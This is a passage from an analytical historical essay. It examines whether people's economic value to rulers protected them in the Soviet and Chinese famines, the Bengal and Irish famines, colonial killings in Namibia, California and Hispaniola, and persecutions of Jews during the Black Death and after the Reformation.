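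Hungry people could still try to leave, but at the end of December the government introduced internal passports to keep peasants out of the towns. On 22 January 1933 it banned peasants from leaving Ukraine and the North Caucasus. The next day's *Directive in Connection With Mass Departure* ordered railway stations to stop selling tickets out of Ukraine to peasants without a certificate from their district authorities. Even a government that cared only about the harvest had a reason to stop peasants from leaving, since those who left would not be there to sow, but the restrictions kept them where there was no food.

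### Aid for the people who sowed

Between February and July 1933 the Soviet government sent Ukraine 176,200 tons of grain as food and almost twice as much, 325,000 tons, as seed. The food came to about 30 grams a day for each inhabitant.

Much of the food went to people who worked. Collective farms distributed grain according to "labor days", the units of work credited to each farmer. In 1932 this grain came to about 250 grams a day per able-bodied farmer in Ukraine and the North Caucasus, which Davies and Wheatcroft call starvation rations. Farms also served meals in the fields. In the Odessa region in September 1932, the average adult received 43.9 meals and the average child 6.8. In December, when there was little work, the adult average fell to 1.8. Some farms shared out grain by the number of mouths in a family, which the party condemned as "kulak equalisation" (*kulak* was its word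 for a rich peasant). During the spring sowing of 1933, people in the famine areas often got a bread ration only on the days they worked.

In a speech on 19 February 1933, Stalin gave this practice a slogan by quoting Lenin's words "He who does not work, neither shall he eat" and applying them to idle peasants. A month later an official report found that rural officials were applying the slogan without any adjustment, in the spirit of "let them perish".

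The government released a small amount of grain to get a crop in return, and it fed people who were fit to work. This probably saved some of the sowers, although it is hard to tell how many, since people strong enough to sow in March were also the most likely to live until June. Workers could share their bread with their families, but families with no one fit to work had none. The government could select people this way without wanting the others dead.

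### Why Ukrainians died at higher rates

Estimates of famine deaths in Ukraine range from 2.6 to 3.9 million, or 82 to 122 per thousand inhabitants, compared with 15 to 32 per thousand in Russia. Some Ukrainian politicians have given figures of 7 to 10 million for Ukraine, which Davies and Wheatcroft consider greatly exaggerated.

Another 1 to 1.5 million people died in Kazakhstan, most of them Kazakhs, who lived mainly by herding. The government forced nomads to settle and took their animals for meat, and most of the herds were gone by 1933. The nomads' labor had been valuable to the state only because they tended herds, so the policy destroyed both their food and the value of their work. Markevich and colleagues leave Kazakhstan out of their statistics because it has no reliable death records for those years.

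Nobody recorded famine deaths by ethnicity in the other republics either. Markevich and colleagues therefore compared 19 provinces in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus, counting Ukraine as one. Among provinces with similar predicted harvests and urban populations, those with more Ukrainians had more deaths. They estimate that an entirely Ukrainian province would have had 51 more deaths per thousand people in 1933 than a province with no Ukrainians. The average in a normal year was 21 deaths per thousand. Harvest size made no clear difference once they allowed for the share of Ukrainians.

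The pattern also holds among districts inside the same province, and among Ukrainians living outside Ukraine. It does not appear for other minorities or in the famine of 1892, so Ukrainian farming or culture is an unlikely explanation. Grain collection accounts for about half the effect. The state's share of the harvest was 18 percentage points higher in an entirely Ukrainian province than in one with no Ukrainians. If Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else, the famine would have killed 92 percent fewer people in Ukraine and 77 percent fewer in the three republics together.

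The last two figures are the least certain because they attribute the whole association between Ukrainian population and deaths to policy. The evidence on the border closure is also uncertain. Death rates are 2.5 to 3.6 percentage points lower just across the border in Russia than in Ukraine, which fits the ban on leaving, but the difference disappears after adjusting for the share of Ukrainians in each district.

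It is also unclear whether officials targeted Ukrainians for being Ukrainian or for resisting. Secret police reports suggest that peasants in the more Ukrainian provinces resisted collectivization more strongly. A Politburo resolution of 14 December 1932 blamed both nationalists and kulaks for sabotaging the grain collections. Yet the Five-Year Plan published in 1928, before forced collectivization, already demanded more grain from Ukrainian provinces than from others with the same production targets. Those quotas would not have starved anyone if the harvests had been as large as planned.

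The gap in death rates between Ukrainians and other groups was widest in the provinces that mattered most for grain. If dependence on people's labor protected them, the gap should have been narrowest there. Markevich and colleagues suggest that the Soviet government repressed Ukrainians because it needed to control the land they farmed. Rubber companies in the Congo similarly had a reason to use terror because they needed villagers' labor.

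### The dispute over intent

Davies and Wheatcroft found no evidence of a program of genocide against Ukraine. They regard the deaths as an unintended result of Soviet policies, made worse by bad harvests. The Russian historians Viktor Danilov and Ilya Zelenin called the famine "organized", though they agreed that Stalin did not want or expect it. Ellman agrees that Stalin had no plan to starve peasants when he began collectivization. By early 1933, however, Stalin was describing many of the hungry as enemies, idlers or thieves, and Ellman thinks he had come to see their deaths as deserved and even useful.

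Ellman bases part of his case on a plan to deport two million people to Siberia and Kazakhstan in 1933. The police estimated that moving them and putting them to work would cost 1.4 billion rubles, or 700 rubles each. Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of the government, thought this far too high and wanted the deportees' own labor to cover it. By July the leaders had cut the plan to 550,000 people, while famine deaths had risen sharply. Ellman infers that starvation was a cheap substitute for deportation. Davies and Wheatcroft, in *Stalin and the Soviet famine of 1932-33*, answer that regional officials were unwilling and unable to take in so many people. They also cite Ellman's concession that the intended deaths may have been only a small part of the total.

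The timing alone cannot show that anyone chose starvation instead of deportation. But the plan shows that the leaders were ready to deport two million people, most of them peasants, in a year when the fields badly needed work. They evidently believed that the villages had workers to spare.

The officials knew that people were starving, controlled the grain and had stopped them from leaving. This was at least lethal neglect. In the blacklisted villages they also cut off supplies as a punishment, which is hard to call anything other than killing. It is less certain that they would have seen the survival of Ukrainian peasants as a failure, since the seed loans suggest that they wanted the survivors to farm.

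### China: a quota that could not follow the harvest

In 1957 Mao Zedong, China's leader, warned party members against "Stalin's mistake" of taking too much grain from the peasants. Two years later his government did the same on a larger scale, causing a famine. Distrust of a minority cannot explain this famine, because it struck the party's own rural supporters, including people in the home provinces of its top leaders.

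Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculate that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, villages kept an average of 2,329 calories per person per day. They put the need at 1,871 calories for heavy work and healthy children, and at 804 for staying alive. The 804 figure seems too low, and the calculation counts all the grain left in the villages as food, though farmers needed some of it for seed. Still, the margin is large enough to show that a shortage spread evenly would not have killed tens of millions, so some villages must have had far less than the average.

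Villages that grew more food often had less to eat. In ordinary years, a province's death rate had little to do with how much grain it produced per person, but during the famine, the more productive provinces had higher death rates. The pattern also appears in the 1990 census, where counties with good soil and weather had unusually few survivors born around the famine years.

Meng and colleagues attribute this to how the state set its grain quotas. It aimed to take everything beyond what villagers needed for food and seed, so productive places owed a larger share of their crop. Officials fixed each place's quota early in the year and, because checking a harvest often took more than a year, based it on output from two or more years before. They collected the quota in the autumn, whatever the harvest.

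The example below simplifies one in their paper. Two villages and a town have equal populations, and each needs 100 tons of grain a year. The harvest then falls by a fifth in both villages.

| Tons of grain | Rich village | Poor village | Town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 240 | 160 | 0 |
| Quota | gives 105 | gives 25 | receives 130 |
| Food in a normal year | 135 | 135 | 130 |
| Bad harvest | 192 | 128 | 0 |
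| Food after the same quota | 87 | 103 | 130 |

The bad harvest totals 320 tons, 20 more than everyone needs, but the rich village starves because it lost 48 tons, compared with the poor village's 32, while their quotas stayed the same. If officials could adjust the quotas, they could take about 85 tons from the rich village and 21 from the poor one, leaving everyone with nearly 107. False reports make the shortage worse. If the rich village's leaders had claimed that its normal harvest was 260 tons to please their superiors, the quota would have been 125 tons, leaving the village 67 to eat.

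Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43 percent of the deaths. The Great Leap Forward, the political campaign of those years, explains some of the rest, since it moved labor and land out of farming and rewarded zeal. But it cannot explain why productive provinces suffered more, because on several measures they were less zealous.

Local leaders often reported too little grain, to keep some for their villages or themselves, and at other times too much, to win promotion. The government set rigid quotas that did not depend on these reports, to give local leaders less reason to lie. But this meant that it also ignored true reports. At a meeting in July 1959 the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of a possible famine, but other leaders blamed any shortfall on weak enforcement. A purge in 1957 had already removed many of the officials who could have checked the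 figures. The Soviet leadership had treated bad news similarly. A district party secretary in the Kharkiv region who said that low yields made the quota unrealistic lost his party membership and went to prison.

The Chinese government began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960, after most of the deaths in the worst year. It sent recent migrants to the cities back to their villages to farm, partly to prevent output from falling further. The 1960 harvest fell anyway, because many surviving farmers were weak from hunger and people had eaten the seed. The government needed these people's work, and losing it reduced the harvest. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, using up 30 million tons of reserves. At a third of a ton per person, that was enough to feed 90 million people for a year, and much of it must already have been in store when deaths peaked in the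 spring of 1960.

Prime-age adults survived the Chinese famine better than children and old people, but this happens in most famines, so it is only weak evidence of selection by fitness for work.

### Bengal: rations for war workers

In 1943 the colonial government of Bengal, a province of British-ruled India, let people starve, though it did not take their harvest by quota. The official inquiry estimated about 1.5 million deaths, and other estimates are as high as 3 million or more. Most food in Bengal was sold through markets, and people's access to it depended on how much money they had and how much the authorities needed their work.

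Japan occupied Burma in 1942, which ended Burmese rice exports to Bengal. The army was spending heavily around Calcutta, and rice prices rose several times over. To keep war production going, the government and large employers supplied cheap food to people in the war industries, on the railways and docks, and in public offices. Rural laborers got no such help and had to buy rice with wages that rose far more slowly than its price. The authorities also removed boats from the coastal districts for fear of a Japanese landing, and many fishermen lost their living.

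The economist Amartya Sen made Bengal the leading example of a famine caused by people's lack of access to food rather than by a shortage. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), he estimated that the rice supply in 1943 was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 percent above that of 1941, when there was no famine. Some historians think the crop failure was larger than the official figures showed. Meng and colleagues point out that if laborers starve because they cannot buy food from elsewhere, deaths should be highest where the harvest is poorest, the reverse of what happened in China.

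Whichever view of the harvest is right, who ate depended partly on whose labor the authorities needed. Starving villagers walked to Calcutta and died on its streets, while most of the city's regular workforce kept its rations. Unlike the Soviet sowers, these workers did not produce the food. The people who planted and cut the rice had no protection, although Bengal needed its next crop as much as it needed its factories. As in the Irish famine a century earlier, there were many more landless laborers than the farms had work for, and an employer who lost one could easily hire another. Buying rice for the city's rations also raised the price of what was left and took some food that villagers would otherwise have eaten.

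### What a peasant was worth in grain

Soviet officials needed a peasantry, but it could survive the loss of millions of peasants. Figures from Ukraine allow a rough estimate of how much grain the state would have had to give up to prevent the deaths. Ukraine's 25 million or so villagers were each about 85 kilograms of grain short of the official requirement for the year. The total shortfall was 2.1 million tons, half of what the state took from the 1932 harvest. Divided by the number of deaths, that is 540 to 810 kilograms for each life saved. The state had taken about 290 kilograms per villager from the 1931 harvest and 170 from the 1932 harvest, so saving one life would have meant giving up what an average villager delivered in two to five years.

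The peasants' future labor gave the Soviet government a reason to leave them enough grain to survive, but many of those who died were too young or too old to farm, and the survivors could still work most of the land. The government also wanted the grain immediately. In the year to June 1933 it exported 1.6 million tons to pay for industrial equipment, enough to feed nearly five million people for a year. It did not have to weigh the peasants' future labor against the grain needed to feed them, because they fed themselves from whatever it left behind. A bad harvest therefore reduced their food before it reduced the state's supply.

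The Soviet government did not rely on births to replace the dead. After 1933 it sent many more tractors to provinces with large Ukrainian populations. Grain output in these provinces caught up with that of other provinces by 1936, although their rural population had still not recovered in 1939. When the government deported most of the inhabitants of Poltava, a Cossack settlement in the North Caucasus, it planned to settle demobilized soldiers in their place.

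A blacklisted village might never deliver its full grain quota, but punishing it showed its neighbors what happened to those who fell short. If one village's starvation made ten others deliver, the state gained more grain than it lost through the villagers' deaths. In May 1933, when deaths were near their peak, Stalin wrote that the peasants were waging a "silent war" against the state. A government that believed this would have seen feeding them as rewarding the enemy.

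After China's famine, its rulers kept the fixed quotas but took much less grain, about 10 percent of the harvest by 1965 compared with almost 30 percent in 1960. The share stayed between 6 and 19 percent for the next twenty years. Harvests per person fell by 5 to 10 percent several times in that period, but no famine followed.

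## Colonized peoples whose land was wanted more than their labor: elimination and neglect compared

The Soviet and Chinese governments needed peasants to farm the land and still let millions of them starve. In many European colonies, settlers wanted the land and had little use for the people living on it. The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe argued that colonists who want labor exploit the inhabitants, while settlers who want land remove them.

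### Wolfe's argument and Dadrian's category

In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006), Wolfe attributed a "logic of elimination" to settlers. Besides killing a people, settlers can expel them or absorb them, as Australian governments tried to do by taking Aboriginal children from their families to raise them as whites. Wolfe therefore distinguished this logic from genocide, though it has often led to genocide.

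Wolfe (2013) notes in *The Settler Complex* that colonists generally begin by trying to make the inhabitants work for them and usually give up before long. They do not want to rely on people they are trying to displace. Workers who know the country and have relatives nearby can easily escape, and many die of diseases the settlers brought. So the settlers import workers who have nowhere to escape to. Queensland's sugar planters used Pacific Islanders, including Fijians, while planters in Fiji used South Asians. The founder of New Orleans proposed trading local Indians for enslaved Africans from the Caribbean, since neither group could easily run away once moved. Imported labor lets settlers do without the inhabitants' work, and each new arrival adds to the demand for the inhabitants' land.

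Wolfe's main example is the American South in the 1830s, when the United States expelled some 70,000 Indians and slaveholders moved hundreds of thousands of enslaved people onto the land. Colonial bounties also support the argument. Monthly Review's *Marx and the Indigenous* recounts Karl Marx's observation that English colonies in North America paid as much for an Indian's scalp as for a live prisoner. That suggests the prisoner's work was worth very little to the colony.

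But the evidence for the theory depends partly on which cases its followers count. Schayegh (2024), in *Settler colonial studies*, points out that scholars who follow Wolfe mostly reserve the term "settler colony" for places where settlers became the majority and gained independence, such as the United States and Australia. Because removal succeeded in those places, they cannot show how often settlers who want land remove the inhabitants. Sai Englert (2020), in *What is at Stake in the Study of Settler Colonialism?*, adds the cases of Algeria, South Africa and Mexico, where settlers took land but also lived off the inhabitants' labor. Englert notes that some colonies moved from one policy to the other.

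The sociologist Vahakn Dadrian had proposed a related category, "utilitarian genocide", in 1975. It was one of five types he distinguished by the perpetrator's main aim, which in this type is wealth. Markusen and Bjørnlund, in *Utilitarian Genocide*, explain that later scholars apply the idea mostly to settlers who killed indigenous peoples for land, gold or timber, and that racism usually reinforced the economic motive. The category is useful for describing motives but does not predict much, because a colonist who wants gold might either kill the people living on the land or force them to mine it.

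### German South West Africa, 1904–08

Kalb, citing the historian Isabel Hull, puts the number of German colonists in what is now Namibia at about 4,640 when war began. *The First Genocide of the Twentieth Century* (Zimmerer 2024) gives estimates of 70,000 to 80,000 for the Herero, cattle herders in the center of the country, and 15,000 to 20,000 for the Nama, in the south. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, wanted to turn both peoples into a working class with few rights. After years of fraud, killings and land seizures by Germans, the Herero rose on 12 January 1904 and killed 123 Germans.

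Many settlers and soldiers then talked of killing every Herero. Leutwein objected in February that nobody could simply exterminate 60,000 to 70,000 people and that the colony needed them as cattle breeders and above all as laborers. He instead wanted the Herero "politically dead" and confined to reservations barely large enough to live on.

Berlin handed command of the war to General Lothar von Trotha. Leutwein repeated his argument about labor, and Trotha replied that the colony was supposed to be for white settlers, who should do the work themselves. On 11 August Trotha's troops defeated the Herero near the Waterberg, a plateau in the north. Most of the Herero fled with their families into the Omaheke, a nearly waterless region to the east. The Germans followed and occupied the water holes along its edge. Major Ludwig von Estorff, who led one of the pursuing units, proposed letting the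 survivors return, but Trotha "wanted them completely exterminated".

On 2 October Trotha issued an order that any Herero found in German territory, armed or unarmed, would be shot, and that women and children would be driven away or fired upon. In an addition for the troops, he told them to aim over the heads of women and children, and expected them to take no more male prisoners (German History in Documents and Images, *Lothar von Trotha's Extermination Order (October 2, 1904)*). But the only place to run was the desert, where thousands died of thirst. Some authors have denied that the order existed, but according to *The great General of the Kaiser*, the Botswana National Archives hold an authentic text.

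Two days later Trotha wrote to the General Staff that "the nation as such must be destroyed" or, failing that, expelled. In the same letter he acknowledged that the governor and other long-time residents considered Herero labor essential, but he rejected their argument. Hull explains the killing mainly by the army's habits and its frustration after the Waterberg battle. Zimmerer thinks Trotha had settled on destruction earlier, and his exchange with Leutwein before the battle supports this.

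Berlin withdrew the order in December. German History in Documents and Images links the withdrawal to a public outcry in Germany, while Zimmerer gives more weight to fear of foreign propaganda and to military failure. Typhus and malaria had weakened the troops, who could not watch the whole edge of the desert, and the Nama had gone to war too. Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of the General Staff, agreed with Trotha's aim but thought Trotha lacked the power to achieve it. The need for workers plays little part in either explanation.

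From January 1905 the army put the Herero who surrendered, and later the Nama, into concentration camps. Men, women and children had to work without pay, and prisoners built a jetty at Swakopmund and a railway inland from Lüderitz. The newspaper report *The Herero Rising* (Otago Witness, 1905) stated that prisoners at the Swakopmund camp died at a yearly rate of 720 per thousand between February and April 1905. At that rate about 18 percent died in three months, nearly the share that died in the Gulag's deadliest year. Of 2,014 prisoners who worked on the railway from Lüderitz between January 1906 and June 1907, 1,359 died. In April 1907 Estorff, by then the colony's military commander, moved the prisoners off Shark Island, in Lüderitz harbor, after 1,032 of 1,795 had died there in seven months.

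The death toll across all the camps is less certain. Erichsen (2005), in *The angel of death has descended violently among them*, attributes a third of all Herero and Nama deaths in the war to captivity. The army counted 7,682 deaths among about 17,000 prisoners, which is far less than a third of the usual estimates of total deaths. If those estimates are right, either the army missed many deaths in the camps or the desert and the shootings killed a larger share than Erichsen estimates.

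A German census in 1911 found 15,130 Herero. Haeussler's *Einleitung* treats this figure with caution because officials knew little about the people they ruled. Between 1,000 and 9,000 others had escaped to British territory. Based on these figures and the prewar estimates, the Herero lost between two thirds and four fifths of their population. The Kupferberg Holocaust Center gives up to 80,000 Herero dead, or 80 percent, but that would require a prewar population of 100,000.

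Leutwein later complained that Germany had spent several hundred million marks to destroy the colony's cattle and two thirds of its workforce. The government declared Herero and Nama land crown property and brought in several thousand new settlers.

### California, 1846–73

In California some colonists wanted Native labor and others wanted the land, so policies serving both aims operated at once. In *An American Genocide* (2016), the historian Benjamin Madley estimates that about 150,000 Native people lived there in 1846, when American forces took it from Mexico, and about 30,000 in the early 1870s. He counts at least 9,492 to 16,094 Native people killed by non-Indians. Disease, hunger and a collapse in births caused most of the rest of the decline.

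Native workers had run the ranches of Mexican California, and they mined much of the first gold. In 1848 the American military governor, Richard Mason, estimated that more than half of the roughly 4,000 miners were Indians, many of them working for ranchers. But the gold rush raised the non-Native population to about 380,000 by 1860. Most newcomers employed no Indians and resented the ranchers who did. They drove Native miners from the diggings, and settlers took the land where Native people hunted and gathered.

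Governor Peter Burnett told the legislature in January 1851 to expect "a war of extermination" until the Indians were extinct. He did not order one, but the state paid for militia expeditions against Native communities, and Congress later repaid much of the money. Volunteers often attacked villages at dawn, in many cases after someone had stolen livestock.

An 1850 California law, titled an act for the "Government and Protection of Indians", supplied labor. A white person could obtain custody of a Native child, or pay a convicted Indian's fine and make the person work it off. Officials could also arrest Indians as vagrants and hire them out to the highest bidder for up to four months. In Los Angeles, employers often paid these workers partly in alcohol, so the police could arrest the same men again the following week. The city's Native population fell from 3,693 in 1850 to 219 in 1870. Employers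 wanted the labor, but each worker cost them so little that they had almost no reason to keep their workers healthy.

The trade in children gave raiders a reason to kill adults. In 1861 a federal Indian agent, George Hanson, had three men arrested who had nine Native children with them. One of the men said that taking the children was an act of charity because their parents were dead. Asked how he knew, he said he had killed some of the parents himself. The legislature repealed the custody rules in 1863, but killings continued into the 1870s.

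### Hispaniola after 1492

The Spanish colonists of Hispaniola (now Haiti and the Dominican Republic) needed the native Taíno to dig gold and grow food. Estimates of the island's population in 1492 range from about 100,000 to eight million, and many historians favor a few hundred thousand. Spanish officials counted about 60,000 Taíno in 1508 and about 26,000 in 1514, and by the 1540s only a few hundred remained.

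The crown let governors assign Taíno communities to individual colonists, who could demand their work. Men spent six to eight months at a time in the mines, away from their fields and families, so food ran short and births fell. Governors could reassign the workers, so colonists had little reason to keep them alive, and some grants belonged to courtiers in Spain who left agents in charge. Bartolomé de las Casas, a friar who had lived on the island, blamed the deaths on wars of conquest and the later killing of those who sought their freedom, and said the motive was gold.

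Disease killed many Taíno, but the first documented smallpox epidemic began only in late 1518, when most were already dead. The government in Spain did try to preserve the labor supply. The Laws of Burgos (1512) required colonists to feed workers, gave miners forty days' rest after five months of work and excused women from the mines after the fourth month of pregnancy. Few colonists obeyed, because replacements were available. Raiders brought in perhaps 40,000 people from the Bahamas, and in 1518 the king licensed the shipment of 4,000 enslaved people directly from Africa. The sugar estates that followed depended on enslaved Africans, as those of the British Caribbean later did.

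Colonists could also massacre a workforce they needed, as they did in Argentina. By 1911 the state had forced Qom and Moqoit people in the Chaco region onto a labor reserve at Napalpí, where they picked cotton for settlers. They went on strike in 1924, after settlers had pressed for a ban on their leaving the region to work elsewhere. On 19 July more than a hundred police and some armed settlers killed hundreds of Qom and Moqoit people. Society for Cultural Anthropology's *On Exterminability* interprets the reserve as a bargain in which people were spared only as long as they worked. Terror against strikers could also have helped get the cotton picked, as terror had helped the rubber companies in the Congo.

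### Ireland, 1845–52

Ireland was part of the United Kingdom and elected 105 members of Parliament, so historians disagree about how far it was a colony. Its population fell from 8.2 million in 1841 to 6.6 million in 1851. A potato disease arrived in 1845 and destroyed most of the crop in 1846. The famine killed about a million people, and more than a million emigrated.

Officials and landlords had thought for years that Ireland had too many smallholders. A royal commission estimated in 1845 that merging the smallest farms into holdings of eight acres would mean removing about 190,000 families. Landlords could earn more from larger farms and from cattle, which need few workers. Domar suggested the same of sheep in medieval England.

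The Conservative government of Robert Peel imported maize in 1845–46. Its successor, under Lord John Russell, relied mainly on public works, which employed over 700,000 people in March 1847. Many jobs paid by the amount of work done, so the weakest earned least. The government then switched to soup kitchens, which fed about three million people a day that July. It closed them by the autumn, although it had just shown that it could feed nearly everyone in need.

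After that, relief came from local poor law boards, which Irish property owners had to fund. Under the quarter-acre clause of June 1847, anyone who held more than a quarter of an acre had to give up land or go without public relief. Opponents warned that this would destroy small farmers. The clause's sponsor, the Galway landowner William Gregory, replied that he "did not see of what use such small farmers could possibly be". The authorities partly relaxed the rule in 1848 by allowing aid to the wives and children of men who kept their land.

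Landlords also had to pay the local tax on holdings worth £4 a year or less, so small tenants cost them money. Police recorded about 250,000 people as permanently evicted between 1849 and 1854, and many others left before the count began. The number of farms between one and five acres fell from about 310,000 in 1841 to 88,000 in 1851.

The Irish nationalist John Mitchel accused the British government of deliberately creating the famine, and the journalist Tim Pat Coogan has more recently called it genocide. Some officials' words support them. Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary and an Irish landlord, told the cabinet in 1848 that improvement required a "systematic ejectment" of smallholders. According to a secondhand account, the economist Nassau Senior feared that a million deaths would "scarcely be enough to do much good". Charles Trevelyan, the Treasury official who controlled relief,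 saw the famine as an act of Providence. In 1849 Lord Clarendon, the head of the Irish administration, accused Parliament of coldly persisting in "a policy of extermination".

Most historians reject the charge that Britain committed genocide in the Irish famine. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda thinks "doctrinaire neglect" describes the policy better, pointing to the scale of the crisis and officials' faith in free markets. The soup kitchens are strong evidence against a plan to kill, because a government that wanted these people dead would not have fed three million of them. No one stopped them from emigrating, either. But officials foresaw deaths when they closed the kitchens, and the quarter-acre clause forced hungry tenants to give up all but a quarter acre of their land to get relief. The British treasury spent less than £10 million on relief, partly as loans, after paying £20 million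 in compensation to slave owners in the 1830s. The policy was lethal neglect, with a deliberate aim of removing people from their farms.

### What turned neglect into elimination

| Case | Labor wanted? | Killing ordered? | Exit | What stopped the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herero, August–December 1904 | By Leutwein, not by Trotha | Yes | Only through desert | Berlin withdrew the order |
| Herero and Nama camps, 1905–08 | Yes | No | Closed | Army moved and then released prisoners |
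| California | By ranchers, little by miners | No general order, but state-funded campaigns | Few safe places | Repeal of custody rules in 1863; fewer campaigns after 1873 |
| Hispaniola | Yes | No general order | Nearly closed | Few Taíno were left |
| Ireland | Little | No | Open to those who could pay | Blight eased; fewer people relied on potatoes |

The table offers little support for the idea that wanting people's labor keeps them alive. Workers died in huge numbers on Hispaniola and in the German camps. Wolfe's argument explains who lost their land better than it explains how many died.

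Neglect kills only people who need something from the power that neglects them. The Irish poor had lost their food, so closing the soup kitchens was enough to cause deaths. The Herero could live without help because they had cattle and wells, so those who wanted their land had to drive them off by force. This suggests that unwanted people are at greater risk of violence if they can feed themselves and of neglect if they cannot.

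Armed resistance also made killing more likely. The Herero uprising brought Trotha to the colony, and Californians often justified massacres as reprisals for stolen cattle. Ireland's 1848 rebellion, by contrast, was tiny. Leadership also mattered. Leutwein and Trotha governed the same people, but Trotha's command made the killing far worse, although the value of Herero labor had not changed.

We cannot tell from these cases how often people are killed or neglected when their labor is unwanted, since historians study them because so many people died. In the American South, the United States mainly expelled Native people, though thousands died on the way west. In the Scottish Highlands, landlords had been replacing tenants with sheep for decades when the potato disease that had struck Ireland arrived in 1846, yet few people starved. Charities, the government and many landlords supplied food,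 and landlords then paid for thousands of tenants to emigrate. The Highlanders' labor was worth no more to their landlords than Irish smallholders' labor was to theirs, but only about 150,000 Highlanders were at risk, and feeding them cost far less.

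## Statistical comparisons of towns and countries

Where records cover many places, economists can compare those where a majority attacked a vulnerable minority with those where it did not, and look for what explains the difference. Some of the best data come from European towns with Jewish communities. The Catholic Church forbade Christians to lend money at interest, so many towns relied on Jews for credit, and Jews also worked as traders and doctors. This is economic complementarity, meaning that one group supplies something the other cannot easily supply itself. If complementarity protects people, towns that relied more on their Jewish residents should have attacked them less.

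### Jewish communities in the Black Death

The plague reached Sicily in October 1347 and killed about 40 percent of Europeans within five years. Many Christians blamed the Jews. In September 1348 torturers at Chillon castle in Switzerland made Jewish prisoners confess to poisoning wells, and the rumor spread along the Rhine. In *Negative shocks and mass persecutions*, Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2019) identified 363 towns that had a Jewish community in 1347 and found estimates of plague mortality for 124 of them. Of these, 58 persecuted their Jews during the plague. There were 53 pogroms and 13 expulsions, and some towns did both.

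A higher death rate could have put Jews at greater risk, because people who had lost more relatives had more reason to look for someone to blame. It could also have protected them, because the plague wrecked trade and credit, which made a lender or merchant harder to do without. On average, each extra percentage point of mortality lowered the risk of persecution by 0.9 percentage points. The estimated risk is about 65 percent in a town that lost a fifth of its people and about 29 percent in one that lost three fifths. In towns that lost less than about 16 percent of their people, however, the risk rose with the death rate.

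How severely the plague hit a town depended largely on luck, such as which ships carried infected fleas. Death rates were unrelated to a town's size or its access to markets, and the towns that suffered most had not treated Jews better before 1347. Mortality itself therefore probably caused the difference. The size of the effect is less certain. After adjustment for 27 characteristics of the towns, it falls to 0.5 points and is only marginally significant. It rises to 1.6 or 2.8 points in estimates that use only the part of mortality explained by a town's links with Messina, where the plague landed, or by how early the plague arrived. Some of the death rates are rough, because researchers had to convert chroniclers' descriptions, such as "decimated", into percentages.

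Jedwab and colleagues tested whether Jews' economic role explains the result by comparing different kinds of towns. Where Jews lent money, each percentage point of mortality lowered the risk by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 elsewhere. They interpret this as a sign that towns protected their lenders when credit was scarcest. But in the same estimates, the lending towns had a much higher risk to begin with.

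| Kind of town | Extra risk of persecution if nobody had died of plague (points) | Extra fall in risk for each point of mortality (points) | Mortality above which Jews were safer than in other towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jews lent money (51 towns) | 60 | 0.8 | About 75% |
| Tenth with the best access to markets | 45 | 1.0 | About 45% |
| Largest tenth | 43 (very uncertain) | 1.3 | About 33% |

At the average plague mortality of 39 percent, the risk was about 29 percentage points higher in lending towns than in others. Jews who lent money were therefore in more danger than other Jews, except in the few towns that the plague almost emptied. The evidence for protection is stronger in the largest towns.

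Jedwab and his coauthors also point to towns near the main Christian banking centers, such as Florence and Genoa, where Christians could replace Jewish lenders. Higher mortality did not lower the risk of persecution there, which they see as a sign that replaceable lenders lost their protection. However, their estimates imply that these towns had almost no persecution at any death rate, so higher mortality could hardly have lowered the risk. If anything, Jews were safer there than in towns where Jewish lenders were harder to replace.

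The study is also not evidence about the value of labor in general. The plague killed workers of every kind, but if the resulting shortage had produced the effect, it should have been strongest in small towns, which could least spare people. It was strongest in the largest towns. Most persecutions also happened too early for a labor shortage to explain the effect. They took place during the plague, which lasted about five months in an average town, while fields lay fallow and incomes were falling. Wages rose only years later.

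The people who benefited from Jewish credit were often not the ones who attacked Jews. In Strasbourg the city council, led by wealthy merchants, refused to have Jews killed on hearsay. Guild members saw the Jews as competitors, and artisans and nobles were angry with the council. They overthrew it, and the new government destroyed the Jewish community almost at once. The Jews of Regensburg, who lent to princes, clergy and merchants, survived the plague years unharmed. After 1400, towns that had carried out pogroms were about a quarter smaller than other towns' growth would predict, though they may have declined for other reasons. Several towns later offered tax breaks to attract Jews back. The pogroms apparently did cause economic losses, but the expectation of those losses had not stopped 53 towns from carrying them out.

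### Competition with Christian lenders after the Reformation

Jews in much of Germany lost part of their special economic role in the sixteenth century. The change did not begin with a plague or war, which would have made its effects harder to isolate. After Martin Luther's break with Rome in 1517, the regions that became Protestant tolerated Christian moneylending, while Catholic regions kept the ban on interest. Luther also urged his followers to educate themselves, which reduced the Jews' advantage in reading and arithmetic. Becker and Pascali (2019), in *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict*, compared more than 1,000 cities in Protestant and Catholic regions over six centuries.

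They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group of places with the change in another over the same period. This removes the effect of lasting differences between cities such as Nuremberg and Cologne. Persecution and the printing of anti-Jewish books both became more common in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones. The shift was larger in cities where Jews had been established as moneylenders before the Reformation, and in trading cities, where lending had been most profitable.

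Luther's own hatred of Jews is an obvious alternative explanation. In a late pamphlet he urged rulers to burn synagogues, confiscate Jews' money and expel all Jews, whatever they did for a living. The pamphlet alone should therefore have made Protestant cities equally hostile whether or not Jews had lent money there. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because Luther attacked usury in particular, and readers in cities with Jewish lenders may have felt that the pamphlet was about their own neighbors.

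The working paper, Becker and Pascali (2016), also covers 452 Prussian counties in the late nineteenth century. Protestant counties had smaller Jewish communities and a smaller share of Jews in banking, and they gave more votes to antisemitic parties in the elections of 1890, 1893 and 1898. By then the Reformation was more than 350 years in the past, and many later events could also explain these differences.

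This is probably the closest historical test of what happens to a minority when its special economic role disappears. Its relations with the majority got worse, and the change lasted for centuries. But the majority came to need Jewish lenders less at the same time as Christian lenders gained rivals they could profit from driving out, so the data cannot separate the effect of the minority becoming less useful from the effect of its becoming a competitor. The results also measure only the difference between Protestant and Catholic cities, not how much persecution rose in the former and how much it fell in the latter. The records count expulsions as well as killings, and most Jewish communities that left a city survived elsewhere.

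### Pogroms in the Russian Empire

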